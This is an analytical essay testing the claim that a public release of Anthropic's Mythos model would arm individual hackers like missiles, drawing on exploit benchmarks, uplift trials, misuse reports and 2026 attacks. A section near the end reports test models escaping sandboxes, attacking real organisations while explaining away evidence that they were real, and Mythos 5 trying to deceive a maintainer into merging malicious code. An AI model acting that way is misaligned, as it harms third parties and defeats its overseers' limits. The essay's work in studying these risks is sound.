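Human checkers have confirmed most of the reported flaws they have reviewed. The largest count is on a dashboard where Anthropic (2026) tracks findings by all its Claude models, including Mythos. By 2 November the models had reported 37,966 candidate flaws. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and judged 94.2% of those to be real. That percentage includes bugs that others had already reported and bugs that maintainers don't intend to fix.

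The severity ratings have held up less well. In April, specialists working for Anthropic agreed exactly with the model's rating in 89% of 198 reports. By May, people had checked 1,752 open-source flaws that Mythos Preview rated high or critical, and while 90.6% were real, only 62.4% were confirmed as high or critical. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compared Claude's ratings with those of the software's own maintainers. Claude rated 91.5% of the flaws high or critical, while the maintainers gave 51.3% those ratings. Maintainers know best how people use their software, though they may have reason to play down its flaws.

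Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities. He also found that the dashboard listed 421 patched flaws while Anthropic's detailed ledger listed 202, and that developers had patched 18 of the flaws before Anthropic reported them. VulnCheck notes that one of those 18 was in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, and that AISLE had supplied the fix well before Anthropic's report.

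Schneier complained that Anthropic withheld the details and asked for trust. The company addresses this by publishing a digital fingerprint of each finding and releasing the details later, so anyone can check that the two match. A match proves that Anthropic had the finding when it claimed to, but not that the flaw was dangerous.

Schneier also found it odd that so few of the flaws had patches. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) shows that by 22 May Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws and knew of 97 patches. By November the company had reported 5,087 flaws and knew of 629 patches. Its first explanation in May was that it was still early in the 90 days developers usually get before a flaw becomes public. By November that no longer explained the shortage. Even if all 629 patches had gone to the 1,596 flaws reported by May, about 60% of those flaws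 would still have had no known patch more than five months later.

Some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, so the true number of patches is probably higher. Many are overworked, and several asked Anthropic to slow down. Others may have decided that the flaws were too minor to fix, which would fit the severity figures. Of the 5,087 reports, 3,225 went to maintainers without the outside check, in some cases because the maintainers wanted them that way, so the total number of reports is weaker evidence than the 6,009 findings that the outside firms confirmed.

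Mythos Preview seems to have improved on earlier models at this stage. Cloudflare thought it had a lower rate of false alarms than human testers, and Epoch AI attributes this partly to its skill with exploits, since a working exploit is close to the best proof that a flaw is real. One flaw in FreeBSD, another operating system, looked harmless because a standard defence should have blocked it. The researchers saw that the defence didn't cover that code only when Mythos Preview built an exploit.

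### Writing exploits

Mythos was furthest ahead of its predecessors at writing exploits. Carlini and colleagues gave models a set of flaws in the part of Firefox that runs web pages' code and asked for working exploits. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times and partly succeeded another 29 times.

The 181 figure counts successful attempts to exploit flaws that Opus 4.6 had found and Mozilla had already fixed in the next version of its browser. Many of the attempts were presumably at the same flaws. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) wrongly describes them as 181 usable attacks made from flaws that Mythos had found. The test left out the sandbox, a barrier that normally keeps a hostile web page away from the rest of the computer. The result shows a huge improvement in skill, but nobody could have used those exploits against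 an up-to-date browser.

Seunghyun Lee and David Brumley designed a stricter test, ExploitBench. It uses 41 known flaws in the engine that runs web pages' code in Chrome, leaves the engine's defences on, and automatically scores each attempt on 16 steps towards full control. Mythos Preview got far enough to run arbitrary code on 21 of the 41. No other model did so with the same set-up, although one did it twice with special tools. Lee had once discussed one of Mythos Preview's methods with another expert, and they had dismissed it as too complicated. Anthropic ran the Claude models itself, but Lee and Brumley checked the transcripts.

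Mythos Preview exploited 157 of 898 known flaws in the intended way on ExploitGym, a larger academic test with defences switched off and a two-hour limit. Opus 4.6 exploited 15. ExploitGym estimates that only 60% to 70% of the flaws can lead to full control, so Mythos Preview exploited roughly a quarter of the feasible ones.

Later versions have improved further, as Anthropic's two system cards show:

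| Test | Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causing a crash in open-source software, no hints | 61.5% | 76.7% | 80.0% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Taking full control in the same test (about 830 starting points) | 0 | 12 | 13 | 4 | 17 |
| ExploitBench, average steps out of 16 | 5.56 | 9.90 | 10.75 | – | 12.61 |
| Firefox exploits, out of 250 attempts | – | – | 221 | 131 | 245 |

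All the models except Opus 4.8 are about equally good at causing crashes, but the models differ widely in their ability to turn flaws into control. The table also shows that success depends heavily on whether the model is given a flaw or has to find one. Mythos 5.1 wrote a working exploit in 98% of attempts when the testers gave it known flaws in Firefox. When it had to find its own flaw in fully patched software, it gained full control at only 17 of about 830 starting points, or 2%. That is still alarming, because an attacker can search many programs and needs only one way in, but Mythos is far from being able to break any program on request.

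The best demonstration from real software is the 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD. Mythos Preview found it and wrote an exploit for it within several hours, with no human help after the first instruction. The exploit let an attacker anywhere on the internet take complete control of any server running a common file-sharing service, without a password. Opus 4.6 could exploit the same flaw, but only with a person guiding it.

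People helped with some of the other results. Mythos Preview produced the first stage of its browser exploits by itself, and Anthropic's researchers then worked with it to make them more serious. One joint effort produced a web page that could take over the operating system of anyone who visited it. This is a reasonable indication of what a skilled attacker could do with the model, but not of what the model does on its own.

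Mythos Preview also failed at some attacks that would have been especially dangerous. In several thousand scans of Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, it found flaws that outsiders could reach over a network, but Linux's layers of defence stopped it from exploiting any of them. Its successful Linux exploits all started from an ordinary user's account on the machine. It also found a flaw in software that keeps cloud customers' programs apart on shared computers, but could not write a working exploit for it.

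Some critics argued that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about as good as Mythos Preview and had caused no catastrophe. Epoch AI found that much of this disagreement came from confusing two versions of Mythos Preview. Some published scores came from an early version, which was close to GPT-5.5, while Glasswing's members had a much stronger one. Several older tests were also so easy that both models scored near the maximum. Epoch AI combined about 15 tests, most about exploits, and estimated that the April version was seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a plausible range of three to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Seven months is a large lead, but a model that followed the previous trend would have caught up with Mythos Preview by about November.

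### Attacking a whole network

The main independent evidence on complete attacks comes from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* begins with puzzles in which a model must break into a system to retrieve hidden text. Mythos Preview solved 73% of the expert-level puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025. On easier puzzles, it did about as well as GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6, according to UC Today's *Is Claude Mythos All It’s Hyped Up to Be?*.

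Mythos Preview outperformed other models on a longer task. AISI built a simulated company network that an attacker needs 32 steps to take over, from first look to full control, and estimated that a human expert would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in three of ten attempts, and it completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. It failed on a second network, which imitated an industrial control system, though it got stuck in the office computers before reaching the industrial equipment.

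In May AISI tested a newer version of Mythos, which finished the company network in six of ten attempts and the industrial one in three of ten (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). Shah concluded that Mythos had gained new abilities within a month. But Epoch AI says the newer version is the one Glasswing's members had been using since 7 April, so the first results had probably understated the abilities of the model Anthropic released. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that AISI estimated in February that models' hacking abilities were doubling every 4.7 months, and that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both exceeded that rate.

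These networks were easier targets than a bank. They had no active defenders and lacked much of the usual security software, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The model was also given initial access to the networks. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended companies once it had access to their networks, but AISI could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. However, the model was still improving when it reached AISI's cap on computing for each attempt, and a rich attacker could let it run longer.

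Scores for this kind of task have risen quickly since. CyScenarioBench, from the security company Irregular, measures how often a model completes an entire attack scenario. Mythos Preview scored 29.2% and Mythos 5 scored 36.7%. By November, Mythos 5.2 had reached 76.3%, Opus 5.5 without safeguards had reached 67.6%, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber had reached 61%. Anthropic says each company's models faced different tasks, so the comparison with OpenAI is doubtful. If the tasks for Anthropic's models stayed the same, the company's best score doubled in five months.

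On Anthropic's own risk scale, a model in the lower tier helps with known methods of attack but still depends on people to carry out large operations. A model in the upper tier can run whole operations by itself and invent new methods. Anthropic put both Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 in the lower tier, but noted in September that Mythos 5.1 was getting closer to the upper one. A company that wanted to exaggerate its model's powers could have chosen the upper tier, although that rating would also have made a public version harder to justify.

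The evidence firmly establishes that Mythos can find flaws and write exploits for them, and its exploits set it apart when Anthropic released it. It can usually prove that a flaw is real, though it tends to overrate how serious the flaw is. Tests have shown it carrying an attack through a whole network only when the network was weakly defended. Some real organisations evidently have such networks, since AI agents that escaped from security tests later broke into several. No published test shows Mythos defeating a large company whose security staff are watching for it. Dimon's first premise is therefore true of a great many targets, but the evidence doesn't yet show that it is true of a bank like his.

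## What the model adds to a single attacker

Dimon's second premise is that a broad release of Mythos would put its power in the hands of individuals. This is trivially true in the sense that anyone with an account could give the model instructions. But it matters only if such a person could do much more damage than before, which depends on their skills, their other resources and what they could do without Mythos.

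### Uplift

A model's uplift on a task is a person's result with the model minus their result with the best other tools. If 10% of beginners can break into a test network with search engines and free hacking software, and 30% can do it when they also have the model, the uplift is 20 percentage points.

The tools available to an attacker without Mythos Preview keep improving. In April that attacker could use Opus 4.6, and by July they could use Fable 5 with its safeguards. Each time a public model improves, Mythos gives less uplift, even if Mythos stays the same.

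Success rates also miss part of the gain. In Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which describes people the company caught using its models for crime and espionage, the investigators judge uplift by the speed, scale and depth of an operation. Different attackers gain in different ways:

- A novice gains the ability to carry out an attack at all.
- A skilled criminal, who can already break into companies, gains time and so more victims.
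- An organised group, which already has specialists and ways to launder money, can do the same work with fewer people.
- A state already employs teams that find zero-days, so its success rate may hardly rise. But it attacks the most important targets, where even a small gain can be very costly to the victim.

Dimon's word "individuals" covers only the first two.

### What an attack needs besides a flaw

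Suppose a blackmailer has used a model to find the missing check in the law firms' document program and to write the script that downloads every file. They still have to find out which firms run the program and which of those have clients with embarrassing secrets. They need a login, because the script doesn't work without one. They also have to avoid detection, since 100,000 requests from one account will look odd to anyone who checks the firm's records. Finally, they have to read the documents, persuade somebody to pay and spend the money without getting arrested.

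Mythos is best at writing exploits, and a good exploit can get an attacker into a system. It is less obviously helpful with the rest of an attack. Anthropic found that the people who misused its models still chose the targets, reviewed what they had stolen and decided how to make money from it. They mostly got in by familiar means, such as stolen passwords, phishing and unpatched devices. The investigators thought AI's help across all stages of an attack was a bigger risk than its ability to produce exploits in bulk.

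This evidence weakens Dimon's case in one respect. If a shortage of exploits rarely stops an attacker, a model that is outstanding at exploits adds less than its test scores suggest. But it also strengthens his case, because it shows that weaker models are already helping attackers with much of the other work.

Beginners still seem to have trouble hiding. Fadilpašić (2026), in *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex*, describes someone who breached 14 companies with publicly available AI agents but left "a few gaping holes" in their own work. Six days before Dimon spoke in Carlisle, IBTimes UK's *How a 15-Year-Old Used ChatGPT to Wipe 46,812 Accounts* (2026) reported that a 15-year-old in Japan faced charges over an attack on the film company Bandai Namco Filmworks. The teenager allegedly used ChatGPT to develop the software for the attack. Such cases may be public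 partly because the attackers were careless, so they are weak evidence about beginners who hid better.

### Trials with novices and experts

The most careful attempt to measure uplift is a randomised trial by RAND, an American research organisation, commissioned by the UK's AI Security Institute. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues describe the trial in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (2026). Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 participants attempted three complete attacks on test systems. Half had access to AI models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and the other half worked without AI.

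AI helped surprisingly little. On the easiest attack, it raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 for technically trained people. Almost nobody finished the harder attacks with or without AI. Novices who completed a challenge were 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical participants were 1.4 times faster. Most of the differences in completion, and the gain in speed, could be due to chance.

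The novices gained most on the first questions of each attack. The researchers took this to mean that AI helped novices get started and keep going. But the models' refusals slowed people down. Half of the participants with AI had a request refused, and 40% of those had to follow up three or more times.

A trial of this size, split by skill as well as by access to AI, could easily miss a moderate effect. A larger problem is that the models it tested were soon out of date. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, a program that lets Claude run commands on a computer. Using Sonnet and Opus 4.6, both publicly available, it solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The human participants had been given eight hours. The researchers used plain instructions that required no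 real knowledge of hacking, and stepped in only when a process froze.

The follow-up did not measure uplift directly, because no novices took part. Its targets were vulnerable machines with nobody defending them. But the follow-up suggests why the first result became outdated so quickly. A beginner may get a step wrong even after a chatbot explains it, while an agent carries out the step itself.

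The follow-up also implies that Mythos gives almost no uplift on these challenges, since a cheaper public model already solves them all. Any uplift must come from harder work, such as writing exploits for well-defended software, where Opus 4.6 usually failed. No participant in either RAND study had access to Mythos, so the studies cannot show how large that gain would be for a person working alone.

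There is also conflicting evidence about who gains most. Hack The Box, a company that sells security training, compared 120 teams using AI agents with 958 human-only teams in a three-day hacking competition. The speed figures in Channel Insider's *Hack the Box* fit the headline of IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026). Elite teams with AI finished challenges 312% faster than those without, while some weaker teams were 12.5% slower with AI because they got stuck in loops. But the increase in challenges solved with AI was smaller among the top 5% of teams (1.7 times) than among all teams (3.2 times).

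The competition didn't assign AI to teams at random, so the teams that used it may already have been better. Hack The Box also wrote *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025* for corporate security chiefs, who are its potential customers. The report's finding that people need skill to supervise AI suits a company that teaches those skills, though it may well have been true of the agents in that competition. The later RAND result suggests that agents now need much less supervision, at least on simple targets.

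### What Anthropic caught people doing

Threat reports describe real attacks, but nobody can rerun those attacks without the AI to measure the difference it made. Anthropic's reporting covers December 2025 to August 2026 and includes very different kinds of attackers.

The case closest to Dimon's worry is that of a single French-speaking activist who attacked European political parties, media organisations and think tanks in the spring of 2026. The activist targeted 42 organisations and broke into at least 14. For a month they ran Claude on access keys stolen from paying customers. With Claude's help, they successfully exploited a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, software that runs many websites, against at least four victims. They took about 140,000 records from one campaign platform, including people's political opinions. They then built a search service where anyone could look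 up people connected with the political movement by name.

One person did this serious harm without Mythos. Anthropic's investigators thought a campaign like this would have required many skilled operators a year earlier. That is an expert judgement rather than a measurement, because nobody knows how skilled the activist was without Claude.

Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and demands payment, mainly gained speed and scale. One went from a single stolen credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Another broke into a software provider and took data from roughly 200 of its customers.

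A Chinese-speaking espionage group in Hunan, which included two undergraduates, had Claude search network equipment for flaws around the clock and found more than a dozen possible zero-days in one month. Although a student with a supply of zero-days resembles Dimon's individual with a missile, these students worked in a team with shared tools and were not beginners. One member of the group was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking.

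AI mainly helped a Russian operation, which Anthropic links to the state hacking group Midnight Blizzard, avoid detection. The group's AI agents tested its malware against security products and rewrote it until the products no longer detected it. Defenders used to gain some time whenever they learned to recognise an attacker's tools, but this group could remove that advantage by changing its tools automatically.

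All these people used Haiku, Sonnet or Opus, which are less capable than Mythos. Anthropic found no malicious hacking with Fable or Mythos. That is mildly reassuring about the limits and safeguards, but Fable 5 had been public for only about two months when the period ended, and Anthropic can count only the misuse it detects.

*AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public database, contains 289 reported attacks since January 2023 in which somebody used AI or probably did. Of these, 80 were in 2025 and 177 were in 2026, up to 17 November. AI carried out part of the attack itself in 13 of the 2025 cases and 79 of the 2026 cases, and only assisted a person in the rest. The evidence of AI use was firm in 146 of the 289 cases. Some of the rise presumably reflects greater interest in AI attacks, since the database includes only attacks that somebody wrote up.

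In *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026), the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, said that attackers were already using AI and that it "lowers barriers for malicious actors". They also expected AI models to transform both attack and defence, a change they put months away. FStech reported this slightly differently, as a warning that advanced AI attacks were "months, not years away".

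The statement therefore supports the direction of Dimon's argument, but the agencies gave no figures and did not estimate what one person could do with one model. They were urging company boards to patch faster and retire old systems. Five months later, public evidence shows more attacks in which AI did much of the work, though few clearly involved one person doing damage on the scale that Dimon's missile comparison suggests.

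### The attacks and outages of autumn 2026

A run of failures and thefts in the autumn had very different causes, and some were not attacks, but together they seemed to bear out the warnings. Pringle (2026), in *Microsoft's Bill Gates shares AI warning*, uses the nickname "Black October" for part of the run.

The largest was the theft of about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's biggest cryptocurrency exchange, on 29 October. The FBI and other American agencies blamed TraderTraitor, a North Korean state hacking group, according to Greig (2026) in *Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft*. North Korea denied it. The final transfers took about 20 minutes, according to Sabin (2026) in *How North Korea perfected the crypto heist*, but preparation had begun in June.

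The thieves got in by posing as recruiters. They put a Binance engineer through two rounds of fake interviews and had the engineer download an "assignment" that contained malicious code (Roberts, 2026, *North Korea used LinkedIn, fake job interviews to trick Binance engineer*). Binance had already stopped 57 other North Korean attempts that year.

The thieves used an AI tool that belonged to Binance, according to both Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, and The Korea Herald's *Binance says fake job interviews, AI tool used in $6 bln theft* (2026). Binance's incident report also included "compromised internal AI tooling" among the methods. The evidence for the tool's role comes from Binance's own investigation, which the company has hired a security firm to check. Nothing in Greig's detailed account suggests that a model found a software flaw or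 that Mythos was involved.

This theft is evidence that an attacker can steal billions without a zero-day, but it doesn't show what an individual could do, because it was a patient operation by North Korea, which had years of practice. UN investigators have found that the country spends much of its stolen cryptocurrency on ballistic missiles.

The US Treasury's financial crime unit opened an investigation into a suspected attack that gave somebody "unauthorized access" to its systems, and attacks on the Department of Agriculture were also reported. Pringle names no culprit in either case and gives no evidence that the attackers used AI. Microsoft's outages and the Federal Aviation Administration's system errors, which grounded flights, were technical faults, not attacks, but they show how much depends on a few computer systems.

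Some less famous attacks are better evidence for Dimon's premise. In October, Deccan Chronicle's *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Dollars* (2026) reported that one hacker had allegedly used AI agents to break into more than 100 companies' websites. Researchers estimated the cost at about $5,000. IBTimes UK's *'It's Not Script Kiddie Stuff'* (2026), which describes the hacker as Chinese-speaking, puts the cost at $50 in its headline, roughly the amount per site. If the researchers are right, one person ran a campaign that would once have taken a team, though breaking into a company's website is usually much easier than reaching its payments or backups.

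In two other cases, the role of AI is clearer than the number of attackers. Google's threat researchers confirmed that an AI system had built and run an attack that stole thousands of logins in under six hours, with hardly any human involvement, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Confirms AI Ran Cyberattack With Almost No Human Intervention* (2026). The security firm TrendAI analysed a campaign against Japanese targets that used 44 AI agents, according to The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026). An attack that needs little human work could equally come from one person or from an organised group running many attacks at once.

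The events of the autumn therefore support a modest version of the premise. Individuals with AI can now attack far more organisations than before, mostly weakly defended ones, but a state still caused the largest loss. Bill Gates told an Axios conference that he would be "stunned" if any week in the next several years passed without a significant cyberattack or similar event in the news. He may be right, but weekly headlines would not by themselves show that individuals had become more dangerous.

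### Why the number of users matters

Even if most people gain little from Mythos, a broad release could do a lot of harm because so many people would have it. A simple formula shows why:

expected harm = number of users × share who are malicious × chance that a malicious user succeeds × damage from each success

All the figures in this table are invented to show the arithmetic. They are not estimates for Mythos.

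| | Public release | Fifty vetted organisations |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 1,000,000 | 50 |
| Share who are malicious | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Chance of success | 5% | 5% |
| Damage from each success | $1 million | $1 million |
| Expected harm | $50 million | $2,500 |

If one user in a thousand is malicious, a public release to a million users reaches 1,000 attackers, of whom 50 succeed. At the same rate, a vetted group of fifty organisations would include an average of 0.05 attackers. If the malicious share were ten times higher, the expected harm would rise by $450 million for the public release and by $22,500 for the vetted group. Vetting should also reduce the malicious share, but most of the difference comes from the number of users.

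Only part of the $50 million is uplift. If 1% of the malicious users would have succeeded with other tools, they would have done $10 million of damage without Mythos, so the model added the other $40 million. If a rival then released an equally good model to everyone, the damage added by Mythos would fall towards zero, though the victims would be no better off.

Each of the fifty organisations also has many potential users. If each gave the model to 200 employees, the same percentages applied to 10,000 users would give an expected harm of $500,000. That is still a hundredth of the figure for a public release, but an employee who turned to crime might know the target well and have a much better chance of success.

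The formula is least reliable for rare attacks that cause very large losses. Suppose a state's hackers have a 1% chance of stealing access to the model from one of the fifty organisations, and then a 50% chance of using it to steal $1 billion. That adds $5 million to the expected harm, or 2,000 times the original $2,500. A short list of users therefore protects very well against a large crowd of small attackers, but much less well against a few capable thieves. Anthropic describes one attempt to reach an unreleased Claude model, by a Russian-speaking criminal who tried more than a dozen ways and failed each time.

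Dimon's premise about individuals is therefore strongest as a claim about the number of users. Some caution before a broad release would be justified if a tiny fraction of a million users attacked badly defended companies, even if the average user couldn't damage a bank.

### When the model does the damage itself

The formula gives an expected harm of zero if no user is malicious, but in 2026 Mythos 5 and other models attacked real organisations while working for people who meant no harm. Dimon's remark understandably leaves this possibility out. The first such case became public on 21 July, six days after he spoke, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment.

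Anthropic then searched its own records and found three cases, which it described in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It found a fourth in August. In each case, testers had given a Claude model a hacking exercise and told it that it had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left it connected. The usual safeguards were off, as is normal in such tests. The models then entered real third parties' systems. One of the four models was Mythos 5.

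In July Anthropic treated these mainly as operational failures, because the models had often described their surroundings as a simulation. By September its researchers had concluded instead that the models had tended to explain away evidence that the systems were real, and had pursued their tasks recklessly. Mythos 5 worried them most. When they replayed its case with stronger hints that the target was real, it usually carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. They found no sign that any of the models had hidden its actions or had goals beyond the exercise.

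The UK AI Security Institute had a similar experience in late July, except that it had deliberately left the internet connection on. UK AISI's *Incident Report* says AI agents took unauthorised action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 test runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of the ten to Mythos 5, out of its 43 runs. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to deceive the maintainer of a real software project into accepting malicious code, but the maintainer refused. The institute found no resulting harm, but UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) still calls the incident serious.

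The institute's researchers then recreated the test in a simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons for believing that its targets were not real people. The model also frequently attacked in situations where it answered, when the researchers asked it directly, that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models behaved similarly, though less markedly.

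These tests don't show how Mythos would behave in ordinary use, because the testers had removed the safeguards and asked the models to hack something. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely when nobody has asked for an attack. In a simulated version of one incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

But a company that uses Mythos to test its own defences also asks it to hack something, so its use of the model resembles these tests more than an ordinary customer's does. The people running the tests worked for an AI company, its testing partner and a government institute, all of which would probably pass any vetting. Restricting Mythos to trustworthy users makes such accidents rarer by reducing the number of people who run it, but does little to make each run safer. Making a run safer requires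 users to keep the model away from systems it shouldn't touch and to watch what it does. Anthropic believes its own incidents would not have happened if the test machines had been cut off from the internet as intended.

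## How far the comparison with ballistic missiles holds

Dimon's third premise, which he never stated outright, is that only states should hold the kind of power Mythos gives. His example was the ballistic missile, a rocket that burns its fuel in the first few minutes of flight and then coasts to its target like a thrown ball. A short-range missile covers 300 km in about five minutes, and an intercontinental one takes about half an hour to reach its target.

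Governments keep ballistic missiles to themselves mainly because the missiles can carry nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Technology Control Regime at a Glance* describes the MTCR, a voluntary arrangement dating from April 1987. Its 35 member countries restrict exports of missiles that could deliver such weapons. The main threshold is a payload of 500 kg and a range of 300 km. According to NTI, an American organisation that works on nuclear risks, the founding governments had used those two numbers in 1985 to define a "nuclear-capable" missile. Governments also keep the missiles to themselves because a target has only minutes to respond, and a private citizen who fired one across a border could start a war. The monopoly is incomplete, since the Houthi movement in Yemen has fired ballistic missiles, though with Iran's help.

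The rules are also less absolute than Dimon's comparison implies. The MTCR describes the technology in space rockets as "virtually identical" to that in ballistic missiles, and its members are most restrained about exporting both. Yet private companies such as SpaceX build and launch space rockets under government licences. Members have more freedom to export a second category, largely equipment and materials that mostly have other uses. So even with missile technology, governments license companies that have a peaceful reason to hold it, and don't insist on owning everything that could do the damage. This supports the weaker version of Dimon's premise, that people should have to satisfy some authority before they hold such power.

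### Missile and model compared

| Property | Ballistic missile | Mythos | Does the comparison hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage | Deaths and ruined buildings | Mostly theft, spying and disruption | Depends on the target |
| Reach | One place, up to thousands of km away | Any vulnerable machine on the internet | Holds |
| Speed | Minutes | Minutes to months | Depends on the target |
| Cost and rarity | Expensive to build and to own | Expensive to build, cheap to use | Fails for users |
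| Copying | Each missile needs a factory | An exploit costs nothing to copy | Fails |
| Attribution | Radar and satellites see the launch | Investigators must piece it together | Mostly fails |
| Defence | Costly interceptors that sometimes miss | A patch, for those who install it | Depends on the target |
| Peaceful use | Almost none | Repairing software and much else | Fails |

The most obvious weakness of the comparison is the difference in damage. Half a tonne of explosive can flatten a block of flats, while the French-speaking activist who stole 140,000 records did serious harm without killing anyone. But the Binance theft cost far more money than most conventional missile strikes, and a cyberattack can also endanger lives, for example if it takes down a hospital's computers and ambulances have to be turned away.

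The comparison understates Mythos's reach. The FreeBSD exploit that Mythos Preview wrote would work on vulnerable servers anywhere in the world. Nguyen's *Scaling Intelligence* describes a spying campaign, disclosed in November 2025, in which Chinese state-sponsored hackers used an earlier Claude model against roughly thirty targets, which would have taken at least thirty missiles to hit. The model did 80% to 90% of the work.

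The speed of a cyberattack depends on how well the target defends itself. A script can empty the law firms' document program within minutes, but the thieves who robbed Binance needed months to prepare. A well-run company has many more chances to notice an attack like the one on Binance than a city has to notice an incoming missile.

A missile is expensive to make and to own. Only a handful of companies can afford to train a model like Mythos, but the search that found the old OpenBSD flaw cost less than $20,000. Unlike a missile, the blackmailer's ten-line script could also go to a thousand other people in one email.

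Attribution matters because governments deter missile attacks by threatening to retaliate, so they need to know who attacked. American agencies blamed North Korea for the Binance theft, and North Korea denied it. But Mythos runs on computers that Anthropic or its cloud partners control, so an attacker leaves a record of what they asked for. Such records let Anthropic describe the activist's campaign in detail even though the activist used stolen access keys. Someone running an open-weight model on their own machine would leave no such record with its maker.

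A finished exploit for an unpatched flaw is closer to a missile than Mythos is. Someone builds it for a particular kind of target, it strikes from a distance, and it loses its value once the target has a defence. Mythos is more like the factory that makes the missiles. This doesn't remove Dimon's worry, because the MTCR's members are as strict about factories for large missiles as about the missiles themselves. But unlike a missile factory, Mythos can also be used to repair the systems its exploits might attack.

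### The same search for attack and repair

Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library on billions of devices, and wrote an exploit for it. The exploit would have let an attacker forge the certificates that browsers use to recognise websites, so a criminal could have set up a fake bank site that looked genuine. The discovery would have been useful to criminals as well as to wolfSSL's developers, but the developers got it first, and Anthropic says the flaw now has a patch.

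The model has defensive uses besides finding flaws. At one of the banks in Project Glasswing, it helped stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after someone broke into a customer's email account and made spoof phone calls.

In the long run, defenders have several advantages. They have the source code, they can search a program before releasing it, and one good patch protects everybody who installs it. Anthropic's researchers therefore expect defenders to gain in the end, and there is already some evidence that defenders can fix their own code quickly. In three weeks, companies using a scanning product called Claude Security patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities with Opus 4.7, a model on general sale. By contrast, maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported by then. The difference is partly due to staffing and severity, since many of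 the maintainers are volunteers and the 2,100 may include minor flaws.

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan discuss fuzzers as a precedent. These programs, which anyone has been able to download for years, feed software unusual inputs until something breaks, and they find flaws on a scale no human could match. Attackers had them too, but defenders could use them better because they had deeper access to their own systems, and fuzzers became a standard defensive tool.

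Fuzzers are a good precedent for Mythos's ability to find flaws, but a weaker one for its ability to develop exploits. When a fuzzer crashes a program, a skilled person must still work out whether the crash is useful in an attack. Mythos can often do this too.

Attackers nevertheless have a strong advantage at the start, because they need only one flaw and can use it the same day. Defenders have to find the flaw, write a patch, check that it breaks nothing else and wait for users to install it. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the American policy institute IAPS, predicts opportunistic attacks on organisations that have underinvested in security for years and have long backlogs of repairs.

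Those backlogs are risky partly because other people can find the same flaws. Garrity notes that researchers using AI increasingly report flaws that someone else has already found, and a criminal could also find a flaw first. In May, Anthropic had not yet reported 827 confirmed serious flaws to the maintainers.

Some systems never get a patch. The maker of a cheap router may have gone out of business, or the engineers at a water plant may be afraid to restart the machine that runs the pumps. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that attackers had the advantage for a while in the internet's early years, when 15-year-olds could knock leading shopping sites and search engines offline. They don't expect this transition to be smooth either.

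### How a head start changes the period of exposure

The two arguments are compatible, since defenders could gain in the end after a few bad years. The damage in those years would depend largely on how long attackers have a working exploit before most users install the patch.

The numbers in this example are invented. A model like Mythos becomes public on day 0, and an attacker with the model needs 10 days to find a flaw in a popular program and write an exploit. The program's maker also needs 10 days with the model to find the flaw, then 14 days to release a patch. Most users take another 40 days to install the patch. With a head start, the maker gets the model before the public does.

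| | No head start | 30 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker finds the flaw | Day 10 | Day −20 | Day −80 |
| Maker releases the patch | Day 24 | Day −6 | Day −66 |
| Most users have installed it | Day 64 | Day 34 | Day −26 |
| Attacker finds the flaw with the model | Day 10 | Day 10 | Day 10 |
| **Exposure if the patch gives nothing away** | 54 days | 24 days | 0 days |
| **Exposure if attackers can also learn from the patch** | 54 days | 35 days | 35 days |

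If attackers learn nothing from the patch, each day of head start for defenders removes a day of exposure, and 54 days removes all of it. This is the argument for giving defenders Mythos first.

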